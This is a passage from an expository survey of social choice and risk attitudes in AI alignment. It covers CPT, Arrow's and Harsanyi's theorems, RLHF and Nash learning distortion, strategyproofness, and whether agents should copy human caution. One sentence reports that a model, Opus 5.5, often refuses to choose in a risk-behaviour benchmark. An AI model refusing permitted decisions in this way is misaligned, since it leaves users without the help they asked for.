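Both routes involve only losses for her, so the loss-aversion factor λ also changes only her influence on the sum. The car takes route A if λ is above about 1.42 and route B otherwise. The two earlier meta-analyses of loss aversion gave 1.49 and 1.31, so the car would take route A with the first estimate and route B with the second.

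Converting each score into the certain delay that would be equally bad gives a common unit. The commuter finds B as bad as a certain delay of 4.96 minutes, so the totals are 8 minutes for A and 7.96 for B, and B wins narrowly. But this assumes that a minute of certain delay is equally bad for both people. Another option is to score each person's best outcome 1 and their worst 0. With only two routes, this is equivalent to a majority vote, and the car sharers tie.

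### Arrow's and Harsanyi's theorems

One way to avoid comparing scales is to use only people's rankings. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this has a price. He considered rules that turn individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking, and asked for four properties:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule gives a complete and transitive group ranking whatever the individual rankings are.
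- Pareto: if everyone prefers X to Y, so does the group.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's ranking of X and Y depends only on how individuals rank X and Y.
- No dictator: no one person's strict preferences always become the group's.

No rule has all four properties. Majority voting, for example, can fail to give a transitive ranking. Suppose three people rank three routes as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. This is a Condorcet cycle, and it leaves the group with no best route even though each person's ranking is consistent.

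Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that Arrow's impossibility theorem still holds when we know how strongly each person feels, unless those strengths can be compared between people. A sum of CPT values avoids this result only because the designer has chosen the scale for each person's values.

John Harsanyi's aggregation theorem of 1955 seems to justify adding. It has three premises:

- Every individual's preferences over lotteries satisfy the conditions for expected utility.
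- So do the preferences of the planner who chooses for the group.
- If every individual is indifferent between two lotteries, the planner is too (Pareto indifference).

The planner's utility must then be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, plus a constant. By the third premise, the planner's expected utility can depend only on the individuals' expected utilities. All of these expected utilities are linear in the probabilities, so the dependence must be linear too. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) uses the theorem to justify weighted sums as the objective for AI systems that serve many people.

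The theorem leaves the weights open, so it wouldn't settle the car sharers' disagreement even if both maximised expected utility. Sen also questioned whether the sum has anything to do with welfare. Suppose one person's penalty for a delay of d minutes is d and another's is d²/10. Both penalties are 10 for a 10-minute delay, but for an hour they are 60 and 360, so a planner who has to delay one of them for an hour will always delay the first. But the second function may only describe a dislike of gambles, and an hour in traffic may be equally unpleasant for both. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) defend the theorem's relevance by starting from a utilitarian ranking of riskless options and extending it to lotteries. The comparison between people then comes from the riskless ranking, since choices among lotteries don't provide it.

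### When people do not maximise expected utility

The commuter violates Harsanyi's first premise. Suppose her companion in the car now has exactly her CPT preferences, so both prefer A. A planner who uses their value function but doesn't distort probabilities assigns each of them a value of −7.6 for A and −4.1 for B, and so chooses B against the wishes of both. A different utility function might lead the planner to agree with them on this choice, but none can do so on every choice. A planner who always follows unanimous preferences must rank the lotteries these two people share exactly as they do. Their ranking violates the independence condition, so a planner who maximizes expected utility can't always follow their unanimous preferences.

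Economists have looked for versions of the theorem that hold without expected utility. In *Social Aggregation Without the Expected Utility Hypothesis*, Blackorby, Donaldson and Mongin require the planner to respect unanimity both before and after the uncertainty resolves. The paper obtains three impossibility results when people hold different beliefs about the probabilities. If everyone accepts the same objective probabilities, aggregation is possible, but only for value functions that meet certain conditions. This matters for route choice because a visitor and a resident may disagree about how often the jam occurs, as with described and experienced risks.

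McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2016), in *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility*, show that much of Harsanyi's approach doesn't need expected utility. For a fixed population, their rule ranks plans the way someone would if they had an equal chance of being each person affected. The rule needs a single ranking that covers comparisons within and between people, which the two car sharers lack. *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance* (2023) also drops the assumption of expected utility, but its dominance conditions still imply maximising an expected total. A planner who adds up CPT values must therefore reject at least one of those conditions.

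CVaR is the average under the worst of a set of probability distributions, and *Representation and aggregation of preferences under uncertainty* reports that preferences can't be aggregated in models of this kind even if everyone uses the same set. For example, two people might each face a 5% chance of an hour's delay and care about CVaR for the worst 5% of mornings, which is 60 minutes for both. Neither minds whether their jams fall on the same mornings. A planner who applies the same CVaR to their combined delay would prefer the jams to fall on different mornings, because the CVaR is 120 minutes if they always coincide and 60 if they never do. The planner can add the two individual CVaRs instead, but the sum isn't the CVaR of anything the group experiences.

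### Different discount rates

People may also disagree about how much the future matters. Suppose the car sharers discount by the day, the colleague with a factor of 0.9 and the commuter with a factor of 0.5. On Monday, they decide whether to take a shared benefit of 10 units on Wednesday or wait for 13 units on Thursday. The colleague always prefers Thursday and the commuter always prefers Wednesday. On Monday, the average of their discounted values is 5.30 for Wednesday and 5.55 for Thursday, so they plan to wait. On Wednesday, the average is 10 for taking the benefit that day and 9.1 for waiting, so they switch to taking it immediately, even though neither person's preference has changed.

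To carry out Monday's plan, the agent has to keep Monday's weights. By Wednesday these are 0.81 for the colleague and 0.25 for the commuter, and waiting is still the better choice. The reward then depends on how much time has passed as well as on the current state and action. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) shows that, in general, if discount rates differ, no reward that depends only on the current state and action can combine the objectives consistently.

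The agent can restore the Bellman equation by adding each person's current weight to the state, much as it can add accumulated reward for a CVaR objective. But if the agent stays consistent in this way, the impatient person loses influence over time. On Wednesday the colleague counts 3.2 times as much as the commuter, and after ten days 357 times as much. Someone who discounts the future heavily may not mind this on Monday, but she probably will ten days later.

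### What pooled comparisons measure

Language-model developers usually combine preferences without explicitly choosing a rule for doing so. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), many people each compare a few pairs of responses. The developer pools the comparisons, fits one Bradley–Terry score per response, and trains the model to produce responses with high scores. The fit treats disagreement between people as noise in one person's comparisons.

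With unlimited data and a separately adjustable score for each response, this procedure ranks responses by the Borda count, a voting rule from the 18th century. A response's Borda score is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) prove this result in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* by setting the slope of the Bradley–Terry error to zero. At the best fit, each response's predicted win rate against a random alternative then equals its actual win rate. The predicted rate rises with the response's score, so ranking by score gives the same order as ranking by Borda count.

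A win rate says little about how much people care. Suppose a company runs one shuttle for 100 employees, who value each departure time between 0 and 1:

| | Early shuttle | Late shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| 55 employees | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 45 employees who take children to school | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0.275 | 0.67 |

If everyone always picks the option they value more, the early shuttle wins 55% of comparisons and gets the higher score, even though the late shuttle is worth more than twice as much on average.

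Inconsistent answers help here because, in the Bradley–Terry model, people with weak preferences often pick the option they like less. With β = 10, the 55 employees choose the early shuttle only 73% of the time, so it wins 40% of all comparisons and loses to the late shuttle. With β = 40, they choose it 98% of the time, so it wins 54% of all comparisons and beats the late shuttle. Pooled comparisons therefore carry some information about how strong people's preferences are, but this information disappears as people answer more consistently.

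Borda scores also depend on which alternatives are in the data. Suppose 60 of 100 people prefer route X to route Y. If the app adds Y′, a slightly worse variant of Y that everyone ranks just below it, X still wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the others. Y wins 40% of its comparisons with X and all of those with Y′, an average of 70%, so it overtakes X. Near-duplicates are common among generated responses. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to responses that closely resemble many others, which requires the developer to decide which responses count as similar.

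A Condorcet cycle is a different problem, because no set of scores can fit it. In the cycle of three routes above, each route beats the next in two-thirds of comparisons. A Bradley–Terry fit would need a score difference of log 2 at every step, or 3 log 2 around the cycle, but the differences around any cycle must add up to zero. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) uses this pattern to explain why a more detailed reward model can fit worse. A crude model that can't distinguish two of the options misses a real preference between them, but a model detailed enough to capture that preference also has a cycle that it can't fit. On both artificial and real data, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

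### How much welfare can a rule lose?

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) studies how bad these effects can get, using a measure called voting distortion (unrelated to probability weighting). Voting distortion is the worst case, over all populations, of the ratio between the highest average utility that any allowed policy could achieve and the average utility of the policy that a method picks. In the shuttle example with perfectly consistent answers, the ratio is 0.67/0.275, or about 2.4.

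Their model assumes that utilities lie between 0 and 1, that each person follows a Bradley–Terry model with the same β, and that the number of comparisons is unlimited. A person who values one response at 1 and another at 0 picks the better one 95% of the time if β is 3 and 99.995% if β is 10. The model also assumes that the utility of a randomized policy is the average utility of its responses. This assumption fails for CPT users, who can value a mixture at more or less than the average of its parts.

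If each person answers one question, no method can guarantee a voting distortion below

(β/2) · (1 + e^{−β}) / (1 − e^{−β}),

which is 1.7 for β = 3 and 5.0 for β = 10. The proof hides a valuable option among worthless-looking ones. With β = 10, let 4.8% of people value option *a* at 1 and everything else at 0, while the others value *a* at 0 and everything else at 0.01. The small group's strong preference and the large group's weak one then cancel exactly, and every comparison comes out even. Option *a* has an average utility of about 0.048 and every other option about 0.0095, but the data give no hint of which option is *a*. With many options, a method will almost always miss it.

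These figures are much better than those in the classical theory, where a rule uses only complete rankings. Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice*, explain that without a limit on utilities, one person with an enormous stake can make the majority's choice arbitrarily bad. Even if each person's utilities add up to 1, the loss grows with the number of options m, at a rate of √m for the best random rule and m² for the best deterministic one. For responses described by d features, their bounds depend on d instead of m, which helps because the number of possible responses is practically unlimited. The bound of Gölz and colleagues depends on neither m nor d, because noisy answers give some information about how strong people's preferences are.

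RLHF falls short of the best possible guarantee. When the policy can choose any response, its voting distortion lies between roughly β and a multiple of β². In practice, developers also penalise the model for moving too far from a reference policy, usually the model before RLHF. Gölz and colleagues proved that the distortion can then grow exponentially with β.

Their construction uses three responses, *a*, *b* and *c*. With β = 10, suppose that almost everyone values *a* at 0.1, *b* at 0 and *c* at 1, while one person in 5,000 values *b* at 1 and both *a* and *c* at 0. Both *a* and *b* nearly always lose to *c*, but this small minority gives *b* a slightly higher win rate against it. If *c* is 100,000 times as common in the training data as *a* or *b*, this small difference is enough to rank *b* above *a*. If the reference policy also almost never produces *c*, and the limit on change keeps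 *c* rare, the trained model can only choose between *a* and *b*. It picks *b*, whose average utility is about 1/500 of *a*'s.

This example depends on training data that differ greatly from the reference policy's output. Gölz and colleagues left open what happens when the two match. In 2026, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues answered that question in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* for a version of RLHF that limits extreme scores. If no response is more than e^B times as common in one distribution as in the other, the voting distortion is of order βB in a representative case, ignoring logarithmic factors. If the distributions match, it is of order β, the best possible rate. In the example, *a* is 50,000 times as common under the reference policy as in the data, so B is at least 10.8.

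Haghtalab co-wrote both papers, and their theorems don't conflict, but their emphasis differs. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* concludes that the loss is fairly moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. How much that reassures a developer depends on where the comparisons came from. B should be small if people compared the reference model's own responses, but it could be large if the developer reused comparisons of another model's responses. Neither paper establishes typical values of B.

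Nash learning from human feedback avoids the problem by not fitting scores. It treats training as a game between two policies, won by the one whose response people prefer, and looks for a policy that no allowed opponent beats on average. In the three-route cycle, this policy picks each route a third of the time. Because even the policy with the highest average utility can't beat it, its own average utility can't be too far below that policy's. Gölz and colleagues proved that the method's voting distortion matches the lower bound, whatever the reference policy and the mix of comparisons.

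| Method | Free choice of policy | Policy close to a reference |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one answer per person | at least β/2 | at least β/2 |
| RLHF | between β and order β² | can be exponential in β |
| RLHF with limited scores | not stated | order βB in a representative case |
| Nash learning | β/2 | β/2 |

The entries are approximations for large β. Nash learning doesn't necessarily protect minorities, even though its worst case is optimal. With only two options, it picks whichever wins more comparisons, so with β = 40 it would choose the early shuttle, just as RLHF would.

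### Max-min, Nash welfare and personal policies

A designer who wants to protect the 45 parents can use a max-min objective, which chooses the option that is best for the worst-off person. The late shuttle gives everyone at least 0.4 and the early one leaves some with 0, so max-min picks the late one. Max-min can greatly reduce total welfare, because it would reject a large benefit to 99 people to spare one person a slightly larger loss. Wojtowicz and colleagues treat max-min as a special case of a more flexible rule, which maximises total welfare while limiting the harm to any individual or group.

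Max-min doesn't solve the problem of scale. In the shared car, the commuter has the lower score on both routes, so max-min picks A, which she prefers. If we divide her scores by three, they become −2.5 for A and −3.1 for B. The lowest score on A is now the colleague's −4, and max-min picks B.

Ranking options by Nash welfare, the product of people's utilities, gives a result that doesn't depend on the scale of each person's utilities. Halving one person's utilities halves the product for every option, so the ranking stays the same. The product also favours equality. In an example from Halpern and colleagues, one response gives everyone a utility of 2, while another gives half of the people 3 and the other half 1. With two people, both responses have a sum of 4, but the product is 4 for the first response and 3 for the second.

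The drawback is that someone must choose a zero point. For the car sharers, a natural zero is what happens if they fail to agree. If each would then take a bus that is always 10 minutes late, A gives gains of 6 and 9.4 over the bus, and B gives gains of 7 and 7.9. The products are 56.7 and 55.0, so A wins. If the colleague could instead take a taxi that is always 5 minutes late, his gains would fall to 1 under A and 2 under B, the products would be 9.4 and 15.7, and B would win. A better alternative makes him harder to please, which gives him more influence. This may be reasonable in a negotiation, but a city might not want its traffic lights to favour people who can afford taxis.

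In a bandit whose arms reward several people at once, maximising Nash welfare, the product of their average rewards, often requires mixing arms. Suppose one arm gives the commuter 1 and her colleague nothing, and another does the reverse. Every policy gives the same total reward, but playing each arm half the time maximises this product. Multiplying one person's rewards by ten doesn't change these proportions. The benchmark for regret should then be the best mixture, as with the whole-run scores discussed earlier, because any single arm gives a product of zero.

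Pooled comparisons aren't enough for either objective if each person answers only one question. As Halpern and colleagues point out, a population that is indifferent between two responses gives the same even split as one divided into two halves with strong, opposite preferences. Two answers per person are enough to tell such populations apart under some assumptions about how preferences depend on the features of responses. The time people take to answer may also help, since it carries information about how strong their preferences are.

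Often the best solution is to give different users different responses. A navigation app can send the commuter along A and her colleague along B if they drive separately. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) extend Nash learning to this case in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*. Their algorithm, GLHF, takes a list of groups that may overlap, such as parents and night-shift workers, and learns one policy whose responses depend on a user's groups. For every group at once, the policy's voting distortion relative to the best single policy for that group approaches the same β/2 bound. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite response that the policy is free to give, the distortion for that group approaches 1.

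The error shrinks like √(m · log K / (T · p)), ignoring smaller terms, for m responses, K groups, T users and a group that makes up a share p of the population. Adding groups therefore increases the error only slowly, but a group of 1% needs ten times as many users in total as a group of 10% for the same error. This rate applies if the algorithm chooses comparisons that involve responses it is likely to give. If it picks pairs at random, m in the formula becomes roughly m²/2. The constants are large, so with four responses, ten groups, β = 3 and a million users, the full formula still allows a group of 10% to fall 0.10 below the guaranteed level on the 0-to-1 scale.

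The method did better than that in practice. Brodkey and colleagues used people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person, and kept other ratings to measure welfare. The average voting distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08 with GLHF and 1.28 with ordinary Nash learning. The result is encouraging, but the test was easy because one person's coffee doesn't affect anyone else's. Personal policies can't help two people in the same car, and a navigation app that sends every risk-tolerant driver along B may cause the jam that the others wanted to avoid. The groups must also be known in advance, both in training and in use.

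### Strategic answers

So far, everyone has answered honestly. But if the car's route depends on the sum of reported scores, the colleague can double his to −8 and −6. The totals become −15.6 for A and −15.2 for B, so the car takes B, the route he wants. The commuter can respond by exaggerating too. Rankings limit how much people can exaggerate, but people can still misreport them. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that with three or more possible winners, every deterministic voting rule without a dictator sometimes rewards a false ranking.

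A rule for combining preferences is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting theirs. Wojtowicz and colleagues study such rules for systems that make many decisions, assuming that each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features. They summarise a system by its impact, a list of how much of each feature its decisions deliver on average. A person's welfare is then linear in the impact, which lets them apply standard results from economics. A rule is strategyproof exactly when each person in effect gets their favourite item from a menu that depends only on other people's reports, so nobody can add to their own menu by exaggerating.

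Two simple rules qualify. One takes a vote on each decision and ignores how strongly people feel. The other, random dictatorship, picks a person at random and does what they want. For the car sharers, this means A on half of mornings and B on the other half. For the shuttle, it gives an average utility of 0.45, which is better than the early shuttle's 0.275 but well below the late one's 0.67. Getting honest answers therefore means ignoring how strongly people feel, which is the same information that pooled comparisons lose. The analysis assumes complete reports of people's preferences, so it doesn't cover someone who manipulates the individual comparisons an agent learns from.

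Random dictatorship may stop being strategyproof when people follow CPT. Suppose the commuter is one of four people, and she gets nothing unless the draw picks her. Her options are the sure 3,000 and the 80% chance of 4,000 from the two-stage game. As in that game, she would take the sure sum once picked. But she has to report her choice before the draw, when she prefers the gamble, so she does better by reporting the gamble. The usual proof assumes expected utility, under which what happens if the draw picks someone else can't affect what she should report.

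## Should an agent copy human attitudes to risk?

With the methods described so far, an agent tries to satisfy whatever attitude to risk a person has. Whether it should do this depends on its purpose. It might aim to predict what the person would choose, to choose what she would endorse on reflection, or to choose what leaves her best off. These aims are easy to confuse because they lead to the same action whenever people choose well by their own standards.

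### One medical decision

*Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (Thoma, 2022) describes a patient who must choose between two treatments and values every remaining year of life equally. Treatment 1 is certain to shorten his life by 2 years. Treatment 2 has a 10% chance of shortening it by 18 years and otherwise has no effect on its length, so he loses 1.8 years on average. Thoma finds it intuitive that either choice can be rational. With the 1992 median parameters, the CPT value is −4.1 for Treatment 1 and −4.9 for Treatment 2, so a patient who follows CPT chooses Treatment 1.

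An agent that aims only at prediction will therefore pick Treatment 1. *Should I State or Should I Show* (2026) takes a similar approach to choices under risk, comparing agents that learn from a person's past choices with agents that follow the person's written instructions.

The patient might not want an agent to copy his habits. Makins (2023), in *Patients, doctors and risk attitudes*, imagines someone who always makes cautious choices about his health but wishes he were bolder, because he keeps missing out on benefits. Makins also imagines a habitual risk-taker who regards himself as foolhardy. A doctor who imitated either man would make a choice that the man himself considers bad. An agent that follows the attitude our patient endorses will pick Treatment 2 if he wishes he were bolder, and Treatment 1 if he is content with his caution.

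It is harder to establish which treatment would be best for him. If a hospital gave Treatment 2 to 1,000 such patients, they would live an average of 200 more years in total than with Treatment 1. But each patient gets only one result. Compared with Treatment 1, Treatment 2 gives him a 90% chance of living 2 years longer and a 10% chance of living 16 years less. Some philosophers hold that his attitude to risk partly determines which treatment is in his interest. If they are right, the average doesn't settle the matter.

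Maximizing the average is easier to justify when one person faces many gambles, as with retirement savings. Clatterbuck and colleagues reproduce a hypothetical comparison by the broker Charles Schwab, in which $10,000 grows between 1970 and 2014 to about $390,000 in a conservative portfolio and $892,000 in an aggressive one. The largest loss along the way was 14% for the conservative portfolio and 44% for the aggressive one. The comparison covers only one period, though, and someone who panicked and sold after the 44% loss would not have earned the higher return.

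People seem to separate these aims when they choose for others. Thoma cites a 2020 meta-analysis by Polman and Wu, which found that people's predictions of what others would choose were largely unrelated to the choices they made for them. It also found that people did not consistently choose more cautiously for others than for themselves.

### Do attitudes to risk deserve respect?

The main argument for copying has three premises:

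- An agent acting for someone should pursue what she values.
- Her attitude to risk deserves the same respect as her values.
- CPT describes her attitude to risk.

Together, they imply that the agent should maximise her CPT score, at least when she alone bears the risk. The claim about respect gets its best-known support from the philosopher Lara Buchak, who defends a theory called risk-weighted expected utility. Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, orders an option's outcomes from worst to best, x₁ to xₙ, with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, and scores the option as

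u(x₁) + Σ (i = 2 to n) r(pᵢ + … + pₙ) · [u(xᵢ) − u(xᵢ₋₁)].

The person is sure to get at least the worst outcome, so its utility counts in full. Each further improvement in utility is weighted by r(p), where p is the probability of getting it. If r(p) = p, the score is expected utility. If r is convex, as with r(p) = p², uncertain improvements get less weight than their probability, and the person avoids risk.

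In Buchak's example, a man compares a stable job, worth 4 units of utility, with a start-up job worth 1 with a probability of 20%, 4 with 50%, 6 with 29% and 7 with 1%. The start-up job has an expected utility of 4.01, so an expected-utility maximiser takes it. With r(p) = p², the start-up job scores 1 + 0.64 × 3 + 0.09 × 2 + 0.0001 × 1 = 3.10, and he takes the stable job. With r(p) = √p, the start-up job scores 4.88, and he takes it. He assigns the same utilities and probabilities to the outcomes in all three cases.

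If the commuter's utility is minus her delay, r(p) = p² ranks routes by the average of the longer of two delays, just like one of the earlier distortion risk measures. Buchak's theory therefore includes those measures, applied to utilities, but has no reference point.

Buchak argues that people whose preferences depart from expected utility in this way have consistent values and reason consistently about how to realise them. Anyone pursuing a goal under uncertainty must decide how much the worse possibilities matter, and weighting them by their probabilities is only one way to decide. *Buchak on risk and rationality III* (2014), a post prepared for a conference session on her book, objects that such a person's preferences don't match her own estimates of what her options are worth. The strength of this objection depends on whether expected utility is the right estimate of an option's worth,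 which is close to what Buchak disputes.

Even if caution is rational, an agent may not have to copy it. For Buchak, an attitude to risk is a way of pursuing goals, not a goal itself. Thoma points out that, on this view, an agent who picks Treatment 2 for a cautious patient is still pursuing the patient's goals by reasonable means. She compares the patient's caution to a shopper's habit of always picking the left of two identical lettuces, which someone shopping for him would not need to respect. Other philosophers hold that people care about the chances themselves. Clatterbuck and colleagues illustrate the difference with a financial adviser who bets a cautious client's retirement savings and happens to win. The client has lost nothing if her caution was only a means to money, but the adviser wronged her if she also minded having her savings at risk.

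Makins avoids this dispute by noting that people have wishes about their own attitudes to risk, whatever those attitudes are. An agent that respects autonomy should follow the attitudes that a person wants to have. This seems the most convincing argument for deference, but it supports copying the attitudes people endorse. Most of the elicitation methods described earlier measure the attitudes people show in their behaviour. To learn whether a cautious user endorses her caution, an agent could show her how much it is likely to reduce her gains over many decisions and ask whether she still wants to be cautious.

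Whether an agent should copy its user's attitude to risk also depends on the agent's role. Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish a proxy, such as an assistant that writes emails in the user's name, from an off-the-shelf tool, such as an investment fund. A proxy should act much as its user would. For most other purposes they favour a menu of tools with fixed attitudes to risk and published track records, such as the share of flights missed and the average time spent in airports. They would also limit the range of attitudes on offer. A driver's boldness, for example, doesn't justify driving 30 miles per hour over the limit, because other people share the danger.

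An agent that doesn't copy its user will have some other attitude to risk. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* reports that the newest language models are mostly close to risk neutral when offered even chances, though Claude Opus 5 is more cautious and its successor, Opus 5.5, often refuses to choose. A risk-neutral agent would send every commuter along route B. Buchak proposes instead that when we don't know someone's attitude, we should assume the most cautious one within reason. Her example is a carpool driver with broken seatbelts, who needs the passengers' permission to drive without fixing the belts, but not to fix them and arrive late. Clatterbuck and colleagues reply that this rule accounts for losses but not for missed gains. The rule seems right for seatbelts, but as a default for retirement savings it could cost people half their pension.

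### Does extra weight on rare events guard against wrong models?

Prashanth and colleagues give another reason to use CPT, which applies even if the designer doesn't want to copy people. They argue that CPT can account for errors in the model because it inflates small probabilities. Their example is the investor described earlier, who chooses between a sure $11 and a stock with a 0.1% chance of gaining $10,000. A tiny error in that probability can change the investor's choice.

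In this example, inflating the probability helps only if the model has underestimated the chance. With the 1992 median parameters, 0.1% gets a weight of 1.4%, so the investor buys the stock. She would also give up the sure $11 if the chance were only 1 in 18,000, when the stock is worth 56 cents on average. CPT lowers the probability at which she switches to the stock, but there is still a switching point, and overestimating the chance now does more damage.

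Inflating the probability of a rare loss at least errs on the side of caution, but it has no effect when the event is missing from the data, because w(0) = 0. A commuter who has driven route B on ten clear mornings estimates the chance of a jam at zero, and no weighting function will change that. Adding one imaginary jam and one imaginary clear morning to her records would raise her estimate to 8%. This correction also fades as real records accumulate, as a correction for lack of data should. A navigation app's records of a million trips give the chance of a jam to within about 0.04 percentage points, yet CPT would still weight a 5% chance as if it were 11%.

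CPT also lowers large probabilities, treating a 95% chance of a loss as 85%, which makes an agent less careful about common dangers. A designer who worries about wrong models would do better with CVaR, which only ever increases the weight on bad outcomes, or with an explicit range of plausible models. *A Black Swan Hypothesis* (2024) attributes some rare, catastrophic events to people's distorted perception of the world, which remains even when the agent's estimates are perfect.

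### Objections to CPT as a goal

Tversky and Kahneman developed CPT to describe how people choose, but a theory can describe choices well without being a good standard for making them. Ahmed, in *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality*, gives the example of transitivity. People who choose apples over bananas and bananas over cherries plausibly don't always choose apples over cherries, but rational choice may still require transitivity. Reinforcement-learning papers often move from treating CPT as a description to treating it as a standard. Lepel and Barakat, for instance, motivate CPT by the failure of expected utility as a descriptive model. That failure matters if the aim is to predict people's choices, but it doesn't show that an agent maximizing expected utility will choose badly for them.

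Defenders of copying human attitudes to risk can reply that some of what CPT describes is also reasonable. Buchak's theory allows any increasing r, including an inverted S, so her argument could cover CPT's probability weights. Her argument doesn't support the reference point or separate weights for gains and losses. A designer could also copy only CPT's value function. If long delays or large losses really feel the way that function implies, a benevolent agent should take those feelings into account without distorting the probabilities. An agent built this way picks Treatment 2 for the patient.

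Clatterbuck and colleagues doubt that cumulative prospect theory is reliable even as a description of how people treat risk. They think the evidence doesn't single out any theory of risk, and that different theories may fit different people, or the same person at different times. They advise learning each user's attitude to risk without assuming a theory. This avoids the error of choosing the wrong one, but it requires more data from every user, and flexible models make it harder to separate how a user values outcomes from how they weight probabilities.

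CPT's inconsistent plans also let others exploit the agent. Suppose the player in the two-stage game described earlier holds the sure 3,000 for the second stage. Before the game, she will pay $1 to swap it for the 80% chance of 4,000. If she reaches the second stage, she will pay another $1 to swap back. Either way, she has lost money and gained nothing. An agent can avoid this loss by foreseeing the second swap and refusing the first, or by sticking to its original plan. Buchak argues that similar objections to her own theory fail. But the CPT formula contains neither safeguard, so the designer has to add one.

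The reference point is the most worrying part because someone other than the user can set it. Clatterbuck and colleagues recount an experiment in which Tversky and Kahneman described two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. When the outcomes were described as lives saved, 72% chose the certain option, but when they were described as deaths, 78% chose the gamble. CPT with the 1992 median parameters produces the same switch, so an agent that copies people faithfully will choose differently depending on how the options are worded.

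A company that sets an agent's reference point could use it to its own advantage. Suppose a broker's client has seen her account fall from $1,000 to $900, and her trading agent can leave it alone or make a bet that turns it into $990 or $800 with equal chances. The bet loses $5 on average. If the reference point is the current $900, leaving the account alone scores 0 and the bet scores −37, so the agent declines. If the broker sets the reference point at the old peak of $1,000, leaving the account alone scores −129 and the bet scores −117, so the agent bets. A broker who charges commission earns money on every such bet.

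A designer could abuse the settings of any score, including the tail share in CVaR, but changing the tail share, unlike moving a reference point, can't turn a cautious score into one that seeks risk. Falling short of one's expectations does hurt, and Buchak's theory can include that hurt because its outcomes contain everything the person cares about. In the disease problem, however, the wording doesn't change who lives or dies. If a system uses a reference point, the user should be able to see it, and the company shouldn't be able to move it without her agreement.

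### Human-aligned risk and fairness

Copying human attitudes might have benefits that nobody designed it for. Leqi, Prasad and Ravikumar (2019), in *On Human-Aligned Risk Minimization*, applied CPT's probability weights to ordinary supervised learning, in which a model learns to predict labels from examples. Training normally minimises the average error, or loss, over all examples. Their method minimises

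E[ℓ · w′(F(ℓ))],

where ℓ is the loss on an example, F(ℓ) is the share of examples with a loss no larger, and w′ is the slope of the weighting function. It uses no reference point or value function.

In an artificial regression problem, 5% of the data followed a different pattern from the rest. Training with the weights produced a lower error on this minority than ordinary training. In a test on predicting reoffending, the method made more mistakes overall, but its error rates differed less between groups. In a third test, a neural network classified faces by gender, with results averaged over ten runs. The gap between white people and others in the rate of favourable labels shrank from 0.088 to 0.083. This reduction is only about a quarter of the standard deviation between runs, and accuracy fell slightly, from 87.67% to 87.51%.

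NeurIPS accepted *On Human-Aligned Risk Minimization* (2019), but the conference's summary of the reviews calls the paper borderline. Several reviewers didn't see why fairness should improve, and the summary describes the effects as small and noisy. It also includes a request for evidence that cumulative prospect theory (CPT) matches human attitudes to risk.

The weighting function suggests an answer to the reviewers' question. With the settings used in the last two tests, w′ is 2.4 at both ends and 0.3 in the middle. The 5% of examples with the largest losses get 11% of the weight, which helps a small minority if the model's predictions for it are very poor. But the 5% with the smallest losses also get 11%, and examples between the 21st and 79th percentiles get less than their normal share, so a minority with moderately high losses would lose influence. The benefit comes from giving more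 weight to the largest losses, which CVaR does more directly. In the artificial problem, CVaR with a small tail share gave the minority a lower error than the human weights did, but raised the majority's error more. These results support training that avoids very large errors, but give little reason to prefer the human pattern of weights.

### Caution that is already in the problem

An agent may also behave like a cautious person without copying anyone. The June 2026 study *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States* solved 495 versions of a problem in which an ordinary reward maximiser tries to stay above a catastrophic level that ends the run. In one version, a safe action adds 1 to the agent's position. A risky action adds 24 with 65% probability and otherwise subtracts 30, for an average gain of 5.1. The agent still plays safe whenever it is within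 30 units of the catastrophic level, because one bad result would end the run and rule out any future gains.

When both actions lose on average, the agent does the opposite. If the safe action subtracts 16 and the risky one adds 30 with a probability of 40% and otherwise subtracts 50, the agent gambles when it is within 16 units of the catastrophe, because the safe action would end the run immediately and a win would postpone the end. In all 69 versions where both actions lose on average, the agent gambled in the states nearest the catastrophe.

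The study also derives a measure that resembles loss aversion. Far from the catastrophe, with a 65% chance of winning, equal stakes and a discount factor of 0.95, a loss lowers the value of the future 2.14 times as much as a win raises it. This is close to the 1992 figure of 2.25, but the resemblance is weaker than it looks because the ratio leaves out the immediate reward and the agent still takes the risky action at that distance.

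The result nevertheless raises the possibility that adding CPT to such a problem counts the same caution twice. The study didn't test this, but a simple case shows how it could happen. Suppose the owner of a delivery robot will pay up to $50 to avoid a 1% chance of a crash. The repair would cost $1,000, so she appears to treat 1% as though it were 5%. But a crash would also cost her $4,000 in future work, which brings the total loss to $5,000. Her $50 limit is 1% of that, so she is maximising her average income. An engineer who overlooks the lost work might fit a weight of 5% to her choices and then put that weight into an MDP in which a crash ends all future work. The robot would then pay up to 5% of $5,000, or $250, to avoid the same risk.

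Some human caution doesn't work this way. The students in the 1992 experiment overweighted small chances of losing money in hypothetical gambles that couldn't have ruined them, and the June study's model omits probability weighting. Before adding CPT, a designer could ask the owner how much she would pay if insurance covered the lost work. If her answer falls to $10, which is 1% of the repair bill, the MDP already accounts for all the caution she needs.
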